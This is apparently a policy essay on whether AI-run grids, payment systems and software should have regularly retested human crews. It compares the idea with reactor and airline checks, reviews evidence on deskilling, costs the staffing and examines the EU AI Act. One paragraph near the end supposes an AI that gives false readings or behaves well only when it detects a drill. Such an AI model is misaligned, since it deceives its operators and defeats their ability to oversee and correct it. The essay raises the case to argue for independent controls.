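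### Airline pilots: frequent checks on a shared design

Airline pilots took recurring flight checks decades before the 1987 reactor rule, so aviation parallels the nuclear system but did not copy it. Under the traditional US rules, a captain takes a proficiency check every 12 months and either another check or simulator training about halfway through that period. Other pilots take the check at least every 24 months, with simulator training in between. Airline employees approved as examiners by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) conduct most of the checks.

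Many airlines now use an alternative program based on an analysis of the job, much like the systematic approach at reactors. It tests the crew together on a complete simulated flight.

A reactor operator qualifies on a particular plant, whereas a pilot qualifies on a type of aircraft, so thousands of pilots can share the same simulators and courses. This makes frequent testing cheaper. AI systems might have the same advantage if many companies used the same system.

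An aircraft in flight also can't stop when something goes wrong, but its crew can fly it to a suitable runway. Recurring tests can apparently work even when a system can't reach a safe state immediately, as long as people know how to get it there.

No US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Engines, navigation, collision warnings and air traffic control had also improved, so we can't tell from this record how much the checks contributed to airline safety.

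The evidence is clearer on what the checks missed. In the February 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, the captain responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls when he should have pushed forward. The FAA then required more realistic stall training but gave airlines until 2019 to begin it, partly because existing simulators couldn't reproduce a full stall accurately. Casner and colleagues found in 2013 that 18 airline pilots handled emergencies well when the emergencies were presented as they had been in training, but much less consistently when they came as a surprise.

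The Boeing 737 MAX did not meet two of the conditions. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and it left the software out of the pilots' manual. Simulators didn't prepare crews for the software's failure, and frequent checks didn't help because the pilots didn't know about it. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing redesigned the software and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

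### Three functions that AI might run

Grid dispatch means deciding how much electricity each power station should produce and keeping power lines within their limits. Payment clearing means working out what banks owe one another and, for simplicity, also covers settlement, which moves the money. Software upkeep means finding faults, fixing them and installing new versions. The table covers the case where AI does most of the routine work in all three.

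| Condition | Grid dispatch | Payment clearing | Upkeep of AI-written software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe state | Partly: cutting off some customers can protect the rest | For a few hours | Partly: an older version may still work |
| Failures slow enough for people | Overloads often, voltage collapse no | Decisions to halt and restart, but not individual payments | Anything from seconds to months |
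| Can be simulated | Mostly | The software, but not how banks will react | Single programs more than whole networks |
| Independent controls | Yes, if companies keep them | Possible, but they must be built | Often missing |
| Stable design | Fairly | Fairly | No |
| Few operators for the value produced | Yes | Yes | Only for the most important software |
| Regulator able to stop it | Can restrict the AI, but can't stop the grid | Yes, briefly | Usually not |
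| Automation that doesn't mislead | Needs separate measurements | Needs a separate ledger | Hard to establish |

Grid dispatch is the closest match. In many US regions, conventional software already recalculates the cheapest workable output for each power station every five minutes. If an AI did this badly, operators could hold the stations at their current output, phone instructions to the large ones and accept higher costs for a few hours. Simulators for dispatchers already exist.

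People can't react quickly enough to stop the fastest grid failures. On April 28, 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about half a minute of the first large loss of generation. Only automatic equipment could have acted in time, but people had to restart the grids, which took until the next morning. A retested dispatch crew should therefore practice preventing overloads and restoring service, and leave split-second protection to simpler machines. Companies would also have to keep a way to reach power stations without the AI. That will get harder as more of the supply comes from millions of small batteries and solar panels, which are too numerous for staff to telephone individually.

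Payment systems can tolerate a brief stoppage. In February 2021, someone at the US Federal Reserve accidentally set off an automated maintenance process during the business day, which disrupted several of its payment services for hours, but banks caught up later that day. A longer stoppage is much worse, because companies need the money they are owed to pay others. In 1985, a software fault left the Bank of New York able to receive government securities but not to pass them on. It had to keep paying for the securities it received, and borrowed more than $20 billion from the Federal Reserve overnight.

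Mistaken payments are also difficult to undo. Transfers through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, are final once it processes them. A crew that discovers an error after ten minutes may be too late to stop thousands of payments. To give people time to respond, a payment system would need automatic limits that pause unusual flows. US stock exchanges already do something similar. For most of the trading day, they pause trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7%, and again if it falls by 13%.

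AI-written software fits the licensing model worst, mostly because it changes so fast. If an AI rewrites a randomly chosen 1% of a program each week, it will have changed 41% of the program after a year and 65% after two (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁴). An engineer who passed a test on the program two years ago would find most of it unfamiliar.

One company could read all the changes, but it would be expensive. If the program has 10 million lines, the AI changes 100,000 a week. At 300 lines an hour, reviewing them takes about 333 hours, the full working week of eight or nine people. Even after reading every change, those people might be unable to fix a serious fault without the AI.

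Returning to an older version is often a safe state, but not if the new version has already altered the company's data. People can also make things worse under pressure. In August 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which increased the bad orders. They had no rehearsed procedure for this, and a drill might well have helped.

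Google and some other companies already run drills in which engineers deliberately break systems or act out past failures. A useful test for AI-written software would have engineers restore a service from backups with the AI switched off, every few months and after any major redesign. This would test a skill that lasts longer than knowledge of particular code. A government could reasonably require the test for software that hospitals, banks or power companies can't do without, but it would be unreasonable to require it of every company with a website.

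### How many people would a payments crew need?

Fedwire handles roughly 800,000 payments on a business day. Suppose an AI ran a system of that size and failed, and two people then had to spend three minutes each checking every payment. That would take 80,000 hours of work, or 10,000 people on an eight-hour shift, and nobody will keep that many people in reserve. Checking only the most urgent 1% would take 100 people.

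A more realistic plan would have a small standing crew that decides when to halt the system, checks its balances against a separate ledger and restarts it. A reserve of staff with other jobs would handle urgent payments. The illustrative numbers below assume that standing staff, like reactor crews, spend one week in six in training, so filling one position around the clock takes 5.9 people.

| Group | People | Full-time equivalent | Basis |
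|---|---|---|---|
| Standing crew | 36 | 36 | Six positions at all hours |
| Instructors and scenario writers | 6 | 6 | Assumption |
| Reserve | 100 | 3.5 | Eight days of practice and testing a year |
| **Total** | **142** | **45.5** | |

At $250,000 per full-time equivalent, this would cost about $11.4 million a year, or roughly six cents per payment. A simulator and a separate ledger would add to that, and the banks would need their own trained staff. Still, cost wouldn't be the main obstacle for a system that moves trillions of dollars a day.

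The estimate depends most on how long each check takes. If a check took ten minutes instead of three, the same reserve could handle only 0.3% of payments. A drill would quickly show which time is more accurate.

### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

The case for copying the nuclear model is much stronger if people lose skills while AI does the work. Bainbridge predicted this loss of skill for automation in general, and some of the first direct evidence of it with AI comes from doctors.

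Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers began using AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during bowel examinations. They switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

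Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Differences in patients' age and sex don't seem to explain the drop, which remained after the researchers adjusted for such factors. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but it also included more men, who have adenomas more often.

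The study was observational, and the doctors weren't assigned to use or avoid AI for a whole period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation, other trends over time and changes in the mix of patients could still explain the result. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same.

Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing things out. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result was a surprise and suspected overreliance (Rogelberg, 2025). If the cause was a change in attention, practice without AI might reverse it fairly quickly.

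A newer study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7% of patients before using AI and in 30.0% after it was taken away. Among experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

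Pedersen and colleagues measured polyps by size, while Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas, so the results aren't directly comparable. The Norwegian data still don't rule out a fall of up to about a quarter in the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp, and the Polish estimate was a fall of nearly a third. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings reassuring too.

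The evidence is therefore mixed, and none of it comes from grids, payments or software. It gives more support for measuring how well people work without AI than for assuming that their skills will disappear. A retest would measure this, and an industry could decide how often to repeat it based on the first few years of results.

### Keeping the ability to refuse

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues warn of a slower and broader loss of control. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because both depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, people could gradually lose influence without an AI rebellion or any single decision to hand over control.

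Tested crews would help with part of this problem. A government's threat to restrict an AI running its payment system would be more credible if crews had recently shown that they could keep urgent payments going without it. Otherwise, the government might still have the legal power to switch the AI off long after doing so had become too damaging.

But a crew of 142 people at a payment system wouldn't restore the influence of the millions whose work was no longer needed. The crew would also answer to its employer, whose interests might differ from the public's. Retesting preserves people's ability to run a system but doesn't determine who decides when they use it.

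### The case against copying it

Human oversight is often ineffective even where policy requires it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and found that they generally relied on people to do things the evidence suggests they can't do well, such as judge when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that these policies can make matters worse because they make faulty algorithms seem safe. He would require agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

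A nuclear-style test could provide this evidence, but only if crews can fail it. Publishing failure rates and using some outside examiners would make it harder for a company to pass everyone.

Retested crews could also be blamed for failures they couldn't prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone," and her paper of that title uses Three Mile Island as one of its examples. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but the human operator in an automated system may end up protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers.

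An individual license could make this worse, because it gives investigators an obvious person to punish. One remedy is to hold companies to the reactor rule for credited operator actions, which requires them to show first that crews would have time to act. If crews wouldn't have time, the company should be responsible for the failure.

Lost speed is a more serious drawback than the expense of salaries. A crew doesn't have to approve every action, just as reactor operators don't approve each movement of an automatically controlled rod. But pauses, spending limits and less frequent design updates all remove some of what makes AI attractive. A company that accepts them may lose business to one that doesn't, so voluntary adoption probably won't last where competition is strong. Electricity grids and central payment systems are easier places to start because they have few direct competitors.

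Independent automated backups would often be a better use of the money. Relays already disconnect customers within a fraction of a second when a grid's frequency drops too far. A simple program could block any payment that would take a bank over a fixed limit. Such backups don't depend on anyone staying alert, and companies can test them thousands of times.

The backups have to be independent of the main system, though. When the first Ariane 5 rocket flew in 1996, its backup guidance computer ran the same software as the main one, and the same error shut both down within a tenth of a second. Simple backups also handle only failures that somebody foresaw. A sensible arrangement would use automatic backups for fast, predictable failures, and people for slower decisions about what has gone wrong and how to restore service.

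Licensing and simulator requalification would not be enough if the automation worked against its operators. Reactor training assumes that equipment fails by accident. A capable AI pursuing some other aim might give false readings, or behave well whenever it detected a drill. Separate instruments and controls would still help, but passing a simulator test would be weak evidence that the crew could regain control.

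### What the EU AI Act requires instead

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known general rule on human oversight of AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output, and stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

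The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the companies and public bodies that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires an examination or sets a date by which people must prove their competence again.

In 2026, the Act also became less demanding about what staff must know. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) still requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, but says they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Reactor licensing, by contrast, requires every operator to pass, whatever the crew's average knowledge.

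Another gap is that the two articles don't require a deployer to show that its staff could do the work without the AI. A stop button that halts the AI safely satisfies the rule, even though a grid or payment system still has to operate afterward. A reactor crew's job, by contrast, continues for days after a scram.

These oversight rules don't apply yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

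The Act would also cover the three functions unevenly. Its high-risk list includes AI safety components in electricity supply, so it would cover some dispatch systems. The 2026 regulation excludes AI used solely for things like performance optimization or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A dispatch AI that could cause a blackout should therefore count as high-risk, but companies may dispute this. Payment clearing and most software upkeep aren't on the list, though EU financial firms have separate rules on the resilience of their computer systems.

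Regulators could add retesting without rewriting the Act. Article 14 lets a provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the provider's instructions. A provider could therefore require deployers to test their human overseers every year with the AI switched off. Few providers will do this voluntarily, because it would make their product more expensive to use.

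Technical standards are a more promising route. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the harmonized standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, with the rest still in development. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the choice standards writers face between checklists, which are cheap but may not work, and tests of real people, which cost more and have to fit each use. A checklist is probably enough for a small office tool, but the standard for an AI that dispatches a national grid could require crews to run a simulated grid without the AI every year, and the company to report how many crews failed.
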